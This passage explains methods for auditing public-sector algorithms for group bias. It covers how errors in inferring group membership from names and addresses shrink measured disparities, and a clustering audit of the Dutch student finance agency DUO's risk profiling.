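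Researchers can also infer group membership from names and addresses, as in the study of IRS audits, but mistakes can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the groups are of equal size and the method assigns 20% of each to the other. If those mistakes are unrelated to the agency's errors, true rates of 6.0% and 12.6% will appear as 7.3% and 11.3%. The measured gap is then 4 percentage points instead of 6.6, and an agency could wrongly conclude that it has nearly solved the problem.

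An agency can search without group data for clusters of similar people whom its system treats unusually badly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied this method to DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, whose checks on students had disproportionately affected those with a non-European migration background. The software groups students by the facts in their files and looks for groups with unusually high risk scores. Someone who knows the population then has to work out who is in those groups. A high score is not necessarily an error, so an agency would have to combine the method with a random audit to find where wrong decisions concentrate. It could then check those cases first, whether or not anyone had appealed.
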